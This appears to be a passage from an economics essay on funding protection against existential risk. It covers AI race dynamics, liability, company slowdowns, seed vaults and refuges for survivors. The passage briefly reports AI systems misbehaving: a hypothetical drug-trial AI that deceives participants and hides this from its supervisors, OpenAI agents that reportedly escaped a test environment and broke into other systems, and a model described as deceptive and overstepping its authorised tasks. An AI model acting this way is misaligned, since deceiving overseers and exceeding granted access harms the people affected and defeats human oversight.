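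The next billion dollars spent on AI safety would be worth it for the American lives saved alone if it removed 1 part in 34,000 of a 1 per cent risk. On Jones's baseline it would remove about 1 part in 90,000, so it would have to be about two and a half times as effective as he assumes before the United States had a reason to pay for it alone. If the risk were 5 per cent, the spending could be half as effective as he assumes and still be worth buying.

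Coefficient Giving says that staff time is the main limit on its own growth, and that the AI safety field has more promising projects than people to work on them. Higher salaries would attract some people to the field, and a budget that grew steadily would give others time to train. A government that tried to spend $310 billion next year would probably waste much of it, even if every other country agreed to pay its share.

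## AI companies: private gains from speed, shared gains from caution

The companies best placed to reduce the danger from advanced AI are also creating that danger, and they profit from building more powerful systems sooner. A comet is different because no country creates it or makes money from its approach.

The Australian economist and politician Andrew Leigh set out a framework for such risks in a lecture, the Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026). The probability of extinction, P, depends on the stock of dangerous capability, A, and on defensive capacity, D. It rises with A and falls with D. For AI, A includes more powerful models, greater autonomy and AI that speeds up AI research. D includes alignment research, testing, monitoring and institutions willing to delay a release. If M is the effort that goes into prevention, then

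dP/dM = (∂P/∂A)(∂A/∂M) + (∂P/∂D)(∂D/∂M).

Both terms on the right are negative, so prevention can work by slowing the growth of A or by building up D. Only the second is possible against a comet, because restraint does not affect the comet's size.

Leigh argues that companies have strong reasons to raise A, since capability brings profits and strategic advantage, but weaker reasons to raise D, since much of the benefit goes to rivals and future generations. The framework shows the direction of this imbalance but not its size. Some work raises both A and D, such as alignment research that makes a model easier to sell and so helps to pay for a more powerful one.

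### What a company stands to lose

The textbook remedy for harm to outsiders is to make whoever causes it pay. Suppose a company worth 1 trillion dollars releases a system that has a 1-in-1,000 chance of killing all 8 billion people. At 1 million dollars a life, extinction is a loss of 8 quadrillion dollars, so the expected harm is

1/1,000 × 8 quadrillion = 8 trillion dollars.

The company cannot lose more than it is worth, so the most it can expect to pay is

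1/1,000 × 1 trillion = 1 billion dollars.

The company's owners gain if the release raises its value by a little over 1 billion dollars, or 0.1 per cent. The threat of a lawsuit doesn't change this calculation, because extinction would destroy the company whether or not the law held it liable.

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses the general case of people and firms that cannot pay for the harm they might do. Someone with 30,000 dollars treats a possible liability of 100,000 dollars exactly like one of 30,000. Such people engage in too many risky activities and take too little care.

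In Shavell's model, the best level of care is the x that minimises x + p(x)L, where x is the cost of care, p(x) is the chance of an accident and L is the harm. A party that cares only about its average wealth and has assets y smaller than L minimises x + p(x)y instead. Suppose, for example, that each doubling of the trillion-dollar company's safety spending halves the risk, and that spending 1 billion dollars brings the risk to 1 in 1,000.

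| Whose losses count | Loss in an extinction | Best safety spending | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's | $1 trillion | $1 billion | 1 in 1,000 |
| Everyone's | $8 quadrillion | $89 billion | 1 in 89,000 |

The company stops at 1 billion because the next dollar would reduce its own expected loss by less than a dollar.

A negligence rule makes injurers pay only if they took less than proper care. Shavell finds that it gives people with few assets a stronger reason to be careful, because proper care frees them from liability. But the rule would not help here, because proper care costs 89 billion dollars, while a careless company spends 1 billion on safety and expects to lose another billion.

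Insurance has a similar weakness. If the person with 30,000 dollars buys 100,000 dollars of cover, 70 percent of his premium pays for losses he would never have borne, so he may prefer not to buy it. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, finds that compulsory insurance tends to improve care when the insurer can observe how careful its customer is, and to weaken it otherwise. No insurer could pay 8 quadrillion dollars either, so insurance works only for smaller disasters.

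The law can also excuse companies from paying. In 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which limits what the nuclear industry owes after an accident. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* explains that the cap helped to encourage private investment. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), each plant site carries 500 million dollars of private insurance. If the damage is greater, the owners of all 95 large reactors share the bill, up to 165.9 million dollars per reactor:

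0.5 billion + 95 × 0.1659 billion ≈ 16.3 billion dollars.

The 2011 Fukushima disaster, which involved three reactors, caused more than 90 billion dollars in damage to the public. American law would cap compensation for a similar accident at 47.8 billion, and Congress would have to decide whether to provide more. Critics call the cap a subsidy for dangerous plants, while supporters value the system's prompt and certain payments to victims. Sharing the bill also gives each owner a financial reason to care about safety at other companies' plants, and a similar pool might do the same for AI companies.

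### Damages after a near miss

*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) proposes that courts award damages for catastrophic risk when an AI system does limited harm in a way that suggests it could have caused a catastrophe, since nobody can collect damages after an extinction. In Weil's example, a system running a drug trial recruits people by deception and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants each suffer 100,000 dollars of harm. The court finds that using the system carried a 0.2 per cent chance of a catastrophe costing 1 trillion dollars on average. That is an expected harm of 2 billion dollars, so each participant receives 20 million dollars in punitive damages on top of compensation.

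The plan could greatly increase a company's expected loss. If the trillion-dollar company's system had a 5 per cent chance of a near miss that would bankrupt the company, the expected loss would be about 50 billion dollars, compared with 1 billion from extinction alone. But a near miss that revealed a 1-in-1,000 chance of extinction would call for damages of 8 trillion dollars, more than the company could pay. It could pay in full only if the chance were 1 in 8,000 or less.

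American courts would probably resist such an award, because they dislike high multiples and the award in Weil's example is 200 times the participants' actual losses. They also require malice or recklessness, which plaintiffs could rarely prove. *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, a summary of Weil's longer paper, therefore looks mainly to legislatures. It also suggests requiring companies to carry more insurance as their systems' dangerous capabilities increase.

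Weil acknowledges that the threat of damages does little to deter companies that expect few near misses. Companies might also learn to prevent the small incidents that lead to lawsuits without making a catastrophe less likely. He wants damages to depend on whether the same precautions would have reduced the risk of both the incident and a catastrophe.

He rejects the Price-Anderson Act as a model for AI. He argues that regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe, but nobody knows which rules would make an arbitrarily capable AI safe, so developers should bear as much of the risk as possible. Ro Khanna, a member of Congress, has called for criminal penalties as well as mandatory liability, according to The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026). The threat of prison can deter managers even if their company could never pay for the harm, but only if courts would still be able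 to sentence them after the catastrophe.

### The developers would die too

Some people reply that AI developers don't need the threat of lawsuits to make them careful, because human extinction would kill them and their families along with everyone else.

Employees' own survival gives them a real incentive to be cautious, but a tiny one compared with the harm to the world. Suppose a company has 5,000 employees who each value their own life at 10 million dollars. Removing a 1-in-1,000 risk is worth 10,000 dollars to each of them and 50 million to all of them, compared with 8 trillion to the world. A selfish employee whose shares would gain 100,000 dollars from the release should therefore favor it.

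The reply is stronger when the risk is large. At 10 per cent, the same employee would want at least 1 million dollars to accept the risk, and probably much more, because the value of a statistical life is reliable only for small risks. A founder who already has billions may also care less about another billion than about staying alive.

However, giving up the project protects the founder only if doing so removes the danger. If a rival will build the same system a few months later, a founder who stops faces much the same risk and has less money. A founder who believes the rival is more careless may even feel safer carrying on. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, reasons partly in this way. One reason he opposes a general pause is that he does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

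### Sharing a discovery and holding back

Safety research and slowing down pose different problems. The research group AI Impacts (2016) applied Barrett's categories to both, with governments in mind. Solving the technical problem of controlling a very capable AI is a single best effort, like deflecting an asteroid, and some country would probably make a serious attempt if there were no race. Slowing down is a case of mutual restraint, because it requires countries to hold back together.

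The distinction also applies to companies, with one complication. Discovering a safety method takes a single best effort, and rivals can use a published method for free, but its use is a weakest-link good because each of them still has to adopt it. If the method makes models slower or more expensive, the least careful developer may leave it out, and the world is then only as safe as that developer's system.

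A company that holds back removes only the danger from its own systems, and it may lose customers, staff and investors to a rival. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that companies also underinvest in preparing for failures, because the benefits are spread widely while the costs fall on whoever slows down or pays for standby capacity. The paper points out that Anthropic's approach allows it to relax safeguards if another developer passes a capability threshold without them. This protects a careful company from being the only one to lose ground, but it also means that one developer's lack of safeguards can lead others to weaken theirs.

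AI Impacts finds some hope in the taboo on nuclear weapons. No country has used one in war since 1945, even when fighting an enemy that had none. That taboo is easier to maintain than one on cutting AI safety tests short would be, because the whole world would notice a nuclear attack, while outsiders cannot easily see when a company shortens a test.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of how much safety competitors would give up to finish first. Each of n teams has an ability, c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s builds the first powerful AI, which succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

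A team scores 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI succeeds, where e stands for enmity. A team does not mind who wins when e is 0, but considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's ability, including its own, and that all of them choose the same s. Each then wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth se more to it than letting a rival win. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. Safety settles where the gain and the loss are equal:

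se/μ = 1/n, and therefore s = μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1.

If every team knows every team's ability, the ablest team wins, but a narrow lead over the second team leaves it little room for safety. With a lead of Δ, it can raise its safety level to Δ/e, again up to 1, before the second team would find it worthwhile to cut precautions and overtake it.

The table shows the chance of disaster, calculated from the model's formulas for μ = 1. At this value, dropping all precautions can make up for the largest possible difference in ability.

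| Enmity | 2 teams, abilities unknown | 5 teams, abilities unknown | 2 teams, abilities known | 5 teams, abilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 80% | 67% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 60% | 42% | 67% |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 10% | 22% |

More teams, more enmity between them, and knowledge of one another's abilities all increase the danger. The last of these results surprised Armstrong and colleagues. The bottom row is relevant to the claim that developers would protect themselves. Every team in that row counts a disaster as ten times as bad as losing the race, yet five teams that know one another's abilities still run a 22 per cent risk of disaster.

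These percentages are not forecasts, because the model simplifies the race. It has a single winner and assumes that caution always slows a team down. The assumption about caution overstates the danger, since real developers can lose business when a careless product fails. The model also understates the danger by assuming that any team can make its AI completely safe if it chooses to, when nobody yet knows how to do that for a very capable AI.

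Slowing a race can conflict with protecting competition. Armstrong and colleagues suggest merging teams, which would reduce the danger in most cases in their model, but regulators in ordinary industries try to stop competitors from merging or agreeing to produce less.

### Asking for a rule that binds everyone

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. They asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the signatories said no company could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". OpenAI helped shape the statement's wording and backed the effort as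 a company.

In September Amodei published an essay calling for slower development. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind agreed, as did Elon Musk, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). President Trump dismissed the idea and asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them.

The prisoner's dilemma is one answer to Trump's question. In the earlier radio station example, Bob gains 25 if he and Sally both pay and loses 50 if he pays alone, so he would vote for a compulsory fee but refuse to pay voluntarily. Similarly, a company that sincerely wants a slower race may support a rule that slows everyone, but keep racing until there is one.

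David Sacks, who chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, thinks Anthropic and OpenAI should just stop. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) quotes him telling them to "go ahead", since in his view they hold a duopoly at the frontier and don't need anyone's permission. He suspects them of seeking regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to its own advantage.

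An agreement between Anthropic and OpenAI would leave out at least one serious competitor, and it could also break the antitrust laws that Sacks does not want to relax. Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The piece also quotes Amodei as writing that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Sacks would have a strong point if only two companies mattered, because each would bear much of the danger it created and could easily see whether the other had slowed down.

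Amodei set out a more detailed plan on 30 November. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* lists five elements, which would bind only companies at the frontier:

- The company assesses the risks whenever it starts to train a new frontier model or use it internally.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders test the model, and regulators can block it.
- Outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's.
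- A much more capable model has to wait 60 to 90 days before it can help to build its successors, except in safety work.
- Regulators block models that pass set levels of capability without matching improvements in safety.

He argues that voluntary measures are not enough because one company that ignored them could endanger the public. The evaluators address part of this problem of mutual restraint by letting outsiders see what a company does. Going by the race model, though, evaluators would make everyone safer by confirming that a rival was being careful, but they could make the race worse if they also revealed how close the rival was to overtaking.

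A 60-to-90-day wait would take up between a sixth and a half of a 6-to-12-month lead over Chinese developers, and each new generation of models could bring another wait. The plan therefore depends on either cooperating with China or slowing it down. Amodei wants both safety talks with China and export controls on chips.

### Restraint or regulatory capture

Asking for a rule while refusing to stop alone cannot show whether a company's motive is safety or profit, because a company that wanted to burden its rivals would do the same. The details of the rule and the company's other conduct are better evidence.

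The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* predicts that heavy regulation would strangle new companies, while large ones could afford to comply. It adds that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gets some of its funding from Coefficient Giving, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic. This connection is a good reason for the government, not the companies, to choose the evaluators.

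The claim about new companies is weaker. A framework that Anthropic published earlier in 2026 would cover only developers that train very large models and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. A fast-growing challenger would face the costs of complying just as it became a serious competitor, but by then it could afford them.

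Companies can also capture regulation by making it too weak. The press obtained a draft bill, which Anthropic had shown to congressional offices, that would have overridden some state laws and required the government to ask a court to block a dangerous model. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, argued that the draft fell far short of the strong federal standard that Anthropic had said should be a condition of overriding state law. Anthropic agreed to revise the wording. By the end of November, Amodei was saying that federal law should be a minimum that states could exceed, and that regulation should not free companies from civil liability.

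Both companies have also slowed down without a rule requiring it, which they would never do in the simplest form of the prisoner's dilemma. Axios reports that OpenAI paused its model training after its AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into other companies' systems. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due for release in October, because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

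Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and paused new frontier releases until it could better detect misuse. It also bars each new frontier model, for 14 days, from helping to build future models. Amodei calls the six-week delay very substantial in such a close race. But the delay is short enough that Anthropic could still hope to keep its place, and the company had released two frontier models earlier in November, according to Actualno's *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026).

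The theory of free riding allows for a little restraint. A company that gains something from its own caution will take some, but will stop long before more caution would no longer benefit everyone else, just as the United States would pay for an asteroid defence but not for its backup. The delays fit this behaviour better than they fit that of a company that ignores the danger or one that weighs all 8 billion lives.

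### What customers, recruits and investors reward

According to Sacks, caution also benefits the AI company itself. A company could owe huge damages if its model enabled a serious cyberattack, and customers avoid models that behave unpredictably. He thinks it is "simply good business" to give up some power for reliability. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks. Few businesses would want to give such a system access to their files, which could explain why OpenAI shelved it.

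Reputation matters too. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Amodei on how Anthropic spreads safer practices to rivals. When recruits say they chose Anthropic because of a practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies usually then become much more interested in the practice, and that customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect. Mowshowitz likes the idea but suspects some candidates praise a practice because they want the job. He also objects that Anthropic encourages rivals to race towards more powerful AI while encouraging them to be careful.

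The prospect of regulation gives companies another reason to act early. A developer that already uses outside evaluators will spend less to comply with a law that requires them, and avoiding a scandal may spare it a harsher law. Anthropic's shares rose 5 per cent on the day Amodei announced the delay, so investors did not obviously punish its caution. But the rise followed a volatile first week of trading and could have had other causes.

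All of these motives are strongest for failures that customers, courts or journalists can see, and weakest for a danger that gives no warning, because outsiders can't tell a company that removed the danger from one that was lucky. In the summer of 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the dangers of advanced AI, graded seven developers on their plans for controlling systems at least as capable as humans. Anthropic got the highest grade, a D, and five of the seven got an F (Grey and Segerie, 2025, *The AI Risk Spectrum*).

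## Seed vaults and refuges: protection for people not yet born

Norway keeps a reserve of the world's crop seeds inside a mountain on the Arctic archipelago of Svalbard. Gene banks, which preserve crop varieties for farmers and plant breeders, send duplicate samples there in case a war, a fire or a long power cut destroys their own collections. By mid-2026 the vault held 1,417,799 samples from 135 depositors, according to the Svalbard Global Seed Vault's *Safeguarding Seeds for the Future*.

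The Norwegian government paid for the Svalbard Global Seed Vault's building. NordGen, the Nordic countries' gene bank, operates the vault, and its *Frequently Asked Questions* puts the cost of the building at about 8.3 million euros, plus 20 million for an upgrade after meltwater leaked into the entrance tunnel. Norway has therefore spent about 5 euros for each of its 5.6 million people. The vault costs about 1 million euros a year to run, and depositors pay nothing for storage.

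Accounts differ on who covers the running costs. The Norwegian Ministry of Agriculture and Food's 2015 web page, *Seeds remain depositors' property*, describes the vault as fully funded by the government. Crop Trust's *Frequently asked questions about the Svalbard Global Seed Vault* says the trust, an independent international organisation, also supports the vault's operations. The trust also pays for preparing and shipping seeds from developing countries.

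A sample in the vault is not a public good, because only the gene bank that deposited it can withdraw it. The crop varieties come closer, because if breeders use an old one to develop wheat that resists a new disease, people in many countries may eat better. The vault cost less than a tenth as much as Europe's Hera mission, and at that price a government can afford to pay out of goodwill or for prestige, even though under the theory of free riding a small country would wait for a larger one to pay.

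People alive today benefit from the Svalbard seed vault. In 2015 ICARDA, a research centre that had kept its gene bank in Aleppo, Syria, became the first depositor to ask for its seeds back. The Norwegian government (2017) reports that the vault returned 38,073 samples to ICARDA's units in Morocco and Lebanon. ICARDA sent newly harvested seeds to Svalbard in 2017. In October 2026 Ukraine deposited 773 samples, its first delivery since Russia's full-scale invasion, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Ukraine transfers samples from national seed collection to Global Seed Vault*.

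The vault would help less after a collapse of civilisation. Survivors would have to reach Svalbard and know how to grow what they found there. The seeds also age, and NordGen explains that gene banks test their own collections to work out when to send fresh samples. That testing would end if all the gene banks stopped working. The vault also cannot store potatoes or bananas, which rarely grow from seed, or cocoa and coffee, whose seeds die when dried and frozen.

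### Refuges for survivors

Unlike seed vaults, refuges protect people. Shulman and Thornley describe refuges as large, well-equipped bunkers whose occupants could survive a catastrophe and then rebuild civilisation. They call refuges "pure longtermist goods", meaning goods that do little for people alive now but improve humanity's long-term prospects. Longtermists are particularly concerned that the distant future goes well.

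Suppose a refuge for 1,000 people costs 1 billion dollars. The chance of a global catastrophe in the next ten years is 1.85 per cent by the estimates behind the catastrophe budget, so the refuge would save at most about 18 of its occupants on average. At 7 million dollars a life, that is worth about 130 million dollars, far less than the cost. The benefit is much larger if future people count, because a refuge that raised humanity's chance of surviving by just one in a million would save 10 billion future lives on average, using Bostrom's estimate of 10 quadrillion future lives.

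Shulman and Thornley cannot argue for refuges from present lives alone, as they did for their catastrophe budget, so they propose that governments fund them only as far as present citizens are willing to pay for the sake of later generations. If Americans would pay 5 dollars each per year on average, the government could spend

5 × 330,000,000 = 1.65 billion dollars a year.

They think this would be enough to build extensive refuges. Each person's benefit in Samuelson's condition would then include what the refuge is worth to them as a matter of conscience. American agencies have occasionally counted such benefits. The Justice Department, for example, has considered what people who do not use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible to those who do.

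A tax has an advantage over a charity appeal here, because someone may be willing to give 5 dollars only if everybody else does too. The 5 dollars is only an illustration, since the surveys that Shulman and Thornley cite measure opinions rather than willingness to pay. In one, 23 per cent of people judged human extinction to be uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that nearly wiped humanity out. The share rose to 50 per cent when people were asked to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77 per cent when they were asked to suppose that future life would be much better than life today.

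Shulman and Thornley want longtermists to promise not to push governments to spend more than citizens are willing to pay. A government that gave future people full weight might build underground colonies whose residents could never leave, and cut pensions and medical care to pay for them. Voters who feared such a programme might reject even the measures that benefit them. They also expect the first refuges to provide most of the protection, so limiting spending to what voters accept would sacrifice little safety. Shulman and Thornley give no figures for how quickly the added protection from each new refuge declines.

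### Does extinction harm people who never exist?

Much of a refuge's value depends on whether it matters that future people exist. On one view, extinction harms only the people it kills, because a person who is never born does not exist to be made worse off. Someone who holds this view can still want to prevent extinction for the sake of the people alive when it happens.

On the opposing view, a good life is good for the person who lives it, so a future with more good lives is better, other things being equal. Its defenders often point out that most people think it would be wrong to create a child who would suffer constantly and die young, although that child does not exist beforehand either. If a terrible life is a reason not to create someone, a happy life seems to be a reason to do so. Opponents reply that the suffering child, once born, would have something to complain about, but if a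 happy person is never created, nobody exists to complain.

Derek Parfit raised the further difficulty that large policies change which people exist after a century or two, because they affect who meets whom and when they have children. If the present generation ruined the soil, the hungry people of 2200 could not say that they would have been better off under another policy, because they would never have been born under it. Most people still think that ruining the soil would be wrong, so harm to particular people cannot be all that matters. But someone can accept this and think only that whoever lives in the future should live well, without thinking it important that anyone lives then at all.

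The dispute therefore matters much more for refuges than for seed vaults. Anyone alive in 2200 will need food, so both sides have a reason to preserve crops. A refuge is valuable mainly because without it there might be nobody alive in 2200. Its value also depends on what those people's lives would be like, and Shulman and Thornley note that some longtermists care more about preventing future suffering than about ensuring that future people exist.

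### What future people cannot do

Future people could do nothing to increase spending on refuges, even if everyone agreed that they count. They cannot vote for a politician who promises one, and they cannot bargain because they have nothing to offer or withhold that would affect anyone now alive. They also cannot lend money to a generation that will be dead before they are born, or sue it for neglecting them, and if humanity dies out, there will be no one to sue.

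A government can fund a refuge by borrowing from people alive today and leaving later taxpayers to repay the debt, which spreads the cost over the refuge's first few decades. But investors seldom lend for centuries, and most of the people a refuge might protect would live long after the debt was repaid.

Countries that all gain from an asteroid defence can agree to split the bill and each come out ahead. A similar agreement with future generations to fund a refuge would make the present generation poorer, so people alive today have to care enough to pay without a return. Those who refuse to pay are not free riding on later generations, because later generations give them nothing.

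Hauser and colleagues (2014), in *Cooperating with the future*, tested whether people would make a sacrifice for those who come after them. Each group of five players shared a pool of 100 units, from which each player could take up to 20. If the group took no more than 50 in total, the pool refilled for the next group. If it took more, every later group got nothing. A player who took 10 units instead of 20 could gain nothing in return, so a selfish player would always take 20.

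When players chose individually, they almost always destroyed the resource because a minority took far more than their share, even though most players held back. In another version, the players voted and each received the median of the five votes. These groups consistently preserved the resource.

A simple calculation shows why the vote made such a difference. Suppose 7 in 10 people take or vote for 10 units and the rest choose 20. One player who takes 20 is enough to push the total above 50.

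| Rule | What has to happen | Chance that the pool refills |
|---|---|---|
| Each player decides alone | All five hold back | 17% |
| The vote binds all five | At least three hold back | 84% |
| The vote binds only three | Two of those three hold back, and so do both of the others | 38% |

Hauser and colleagues also tested a vote that bound only some of the players, and it failed to protect the resource. The vote that bound everyone did better than this calculation suggests, partly because it reassured people who were willing to hold back only if others did.

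The experiment supports using taxes to pay for refuges, but only where most voters already care about later generations. The version in which the vote bound only three of the five players resembles a treaty that some large countries refuse to join. The later groups were also participants in the same study, and players may feel more sympathy for them than for strangers a thousand years away.

Jacquet and colleagues (2013), in *Intra- and intergenerational discounting in the climate game*, found much less generosity when no one could make the group's members contribute. They used the same 120-euro game as Milinski and colleagues, but each player in a successful group also earned 45 euros. Seven of 10 groups reached the target when the reward came the next day, and 4 of 11 did when it came seven weeks later. In a third version, the reward money went to planting oak trees, which would mostly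 benefit later generations, and none of the 11 groups reached the target.

Impatience does not easily explain the effect of the seven-week wait. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) cites an analysis of many experiments in which adults discounted the future by about 33 per cent a year on average. At that rate, 45 euros received in seven weeks is worth about 43 euros now, still far more than the 20 euros each player had to pay. With so few groups, the difference between 7 of 10 and 4 of 11 could be due to chance. The result for the trees is clearer, but it shows reluctance to pay for other people's benefit more than impatience, because those players gave up the money entirely.

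### A century at 1, 3 and 7 per cent

Governments apply much lower discount rates than people do in experiments. Besides the 7 per cent applied to the catastrophe budget, US agencies use rates of 2 and 3 per cent. Over a century, small differences between these rates become enormous. At a discount rate r, a benefit of 1 billion dollars in 100 years is worth

1 billion ÷ (1 + r)¹⁰⁰

today.

| Discount rate | 1 billion dollars in 100 years | 1 billion dollars every year for ever |
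|---|---|---|
| 1% | 370 million | 100 billion |
| 3% | 52 million | 33 billion |
| 7% | 1.2 million | 14 billion |

At 7 per cent, a government would spend no more to save 868 people a century from now than to save one person today. The last column matters more for existential risk because it shows that, even at 1 per cent, an endless future is worth only as much as 100 years at today's value. Any of these rates therefore removes nearly all of Bostrom's 10 quadrillion lives from the calculation.

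It makes sense to discount future money because money can be invested. At a return of 3 per cent a year, 52 million dollars will grow to 1 billion in a century, so nobody should pay more than 52 million now for a benefit of 1 billion then. Lives do not earn interest, and people tend to value their own safety more as they grow richer. If the value of a statistical life rises by 2 per cent a year, discounting at 3 per cent reduces the weight of a future life by only about 1 per cent a year.

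Discount rates also reflect impatience, which is a much weaker reason for neglecting a refuge. People prefer to have their own pleasures sooner, but this does not show that someone born in 2126 matters less than someone born today.

### Does fear of extinction make people less patient?

The risk of extinction is a reason to discount future benefits, since a benefit is worth nothing if nobody is alive to enjoy it. Growiec and Prettner argue that this creates a paradox, because a greater danger of extinction weakens people's incentive to prevent it.

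In their model, m is a person's yearly chance of dying from ordinary causes and M is the yearly chance that everyone dies. A selfish person gives next year a weight of (1 − m)(1 − M), because either kind of death would end their enjoyment. People who care about their descendants need not discount for their own deaths, since their children can enjoy what they leave behind. If births exactly replace deaths, m drops out, but M remains because extinction would kill the children too. Next year's weight is then 1 − M.

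Suppose people believe the yearly risk of extinction is 0.1 per cent, then learn that it is 1 per cent. Their estimate of the chance that anyone will be alive in a century falls from 90 per cent to 37 per cent, so they have less reason to plant a forest or build a railway. Growiec and Prettner conclude that they also have less reason to invest in preventing extinction.

But a higher risk also leaves more to prevent. The table includes a test of this, in which people discount the future by another 1 per cent a year for other reasons. The whole future is then worth about 1/(0.01 + M) years like the present one.

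| Yearly risk of extinction | Value of the future | Gain from halving the risk for one year | Gain from halving it permanently |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 91 years | 17 days | 4 years |
| 1% | 50 years | 3 months | 17 years |
| 10% | 9 years | 5½ months | 8 years |

When the yearly risk rises from 0.1 to 1 per cent, the future loses almost half its value, but permanently halving the risk becomes about four times as valuable. At 10 per cent, halving it is worth less than at 1 per cent, because humanity would probably still not last long. Halving the risk is worth most when the yearly risk is about 1.4 times the rate at which people discount the future for other reasons. Economists' models of whole economies typically use a rate of about 5 per cent, according to Growiec and Prettner. At that rate, a higher risk would make halving it less valuable only above a yearly risk of about 7 per cent.

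The paradox does hold under their assumptions, which include no other reason for discounting. Halving a risk of 0.1 per cent then adds 1,000 years to humanity's expected future, while halving a risk of 1 per cent adds 100. The paradox also holds for a project that removes a fixed amount of risk. With the extra 1 per cent discount, permanently removing 0.05 percentage points is worth about 4 years when the risk is 0.1 per cent and about 1 year when it is 1 per cent.

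Even so, warning people about extinction is unlikely to backfire. Growiec and Prettner observe that politicians mostly behave as if the risk were close to zero. Someone who thinks the risk is zero has no reason to spend anything on prevention, so learning that it is larger can only strengthen the case for spending. Growiec and Prettner also allow an exception to the paradox, which is that people may support a measure if they are convinced it will lower the risk, because they can then expect a longer future.

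### Would a richer world buy more safety?

If future people are richer, they may protect themselves better than the present generation does. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) models a single planner who decides each year how much of the world's potential consumption to give up for safety. In the model, new technology makes the world richer but also more dangerous, unless the planner restricts its use or pays for protection.

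Growth changes the planner's choice because extra consumption matters less to people who already have plenty. In the model, the number γ describes how quickly consumption loses importance as people get richer. When γ is 1, giving up 1 per cent of consumption hurts a rich society exactly as much as a poor one. When γ is 1.5, a typical value in economics, the same 1 per cent sacrifice hurts about 29 per cent less each time consumption doubles. Survival does not become less valuable, so a rich enough planner buys more and more safety.

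In the main example, the planner at first gives up no consumption for safety, and the yearly risk of extinction rises with technology. The risk is about 0.1 per cent today, peaks at nearly 0.2 per cent in about 25 years and then falls as the planner starts to give up consumption. In the long run, potential consumption grows by 2 per cent a year but actual consumption by only 0.8 per cent, because the rest of the growth goes to safety. Humanity has about a 65 per cent chance of avoiding man-made extinction for ever. Jumping ten years ahead in technology today would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points, because the world would spend less time in the dangerous period.

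These figures illustrate the model and are not forecasts. If γ is 1 or less, the planner never reduces the risk fast enough, and extinction is eventually certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also find that faster growth can raise the total risk when the danger comes from developing new technologies rather than from having them. AI may be dangerous in this way. According to the abstract of a revised version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), the growth rate that minimises risk is typically above zero and may be high.

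The main objection is that no such planner exists. A planner who ruled the world would have nobody to deter with nuclear weapons and no rival to race to a dangerous AI. Real governments build such weapons and join such races partly because they can afford to. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies competing to build AI with human-level abilities in every area. When the market is large enough, the companies race even though they expect success to leave them worse off. Giving each company more resources always speeds up the race.

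Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that their result assumes good policy, and that a severe and lasting policy failure could reverse it. Their equations can also roughly show the effect of free riding. Suppose four identical countries replace the planner, and each counts only the benefits to its own people. With the numbers from the main example, they would start paying for safety about 45 years later than the planner, and the yearly risk would peak about two and a half times as high.

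The planner also neglects future generations, by discounting their welfare at 2 per cent a year. If each of the four countries counted everyone now alive, its estimate of the benefit of preventing extinction would be four times as large. Discounting at 0.1 per cent instead of 2 could make survival worth up to 20 times as much, provided the risk fell low enough for humanity to last. Governments could agree by treaty to count one another's citizens, but a lower discount rate would need the support of voters who will not live to see most of the benefit.
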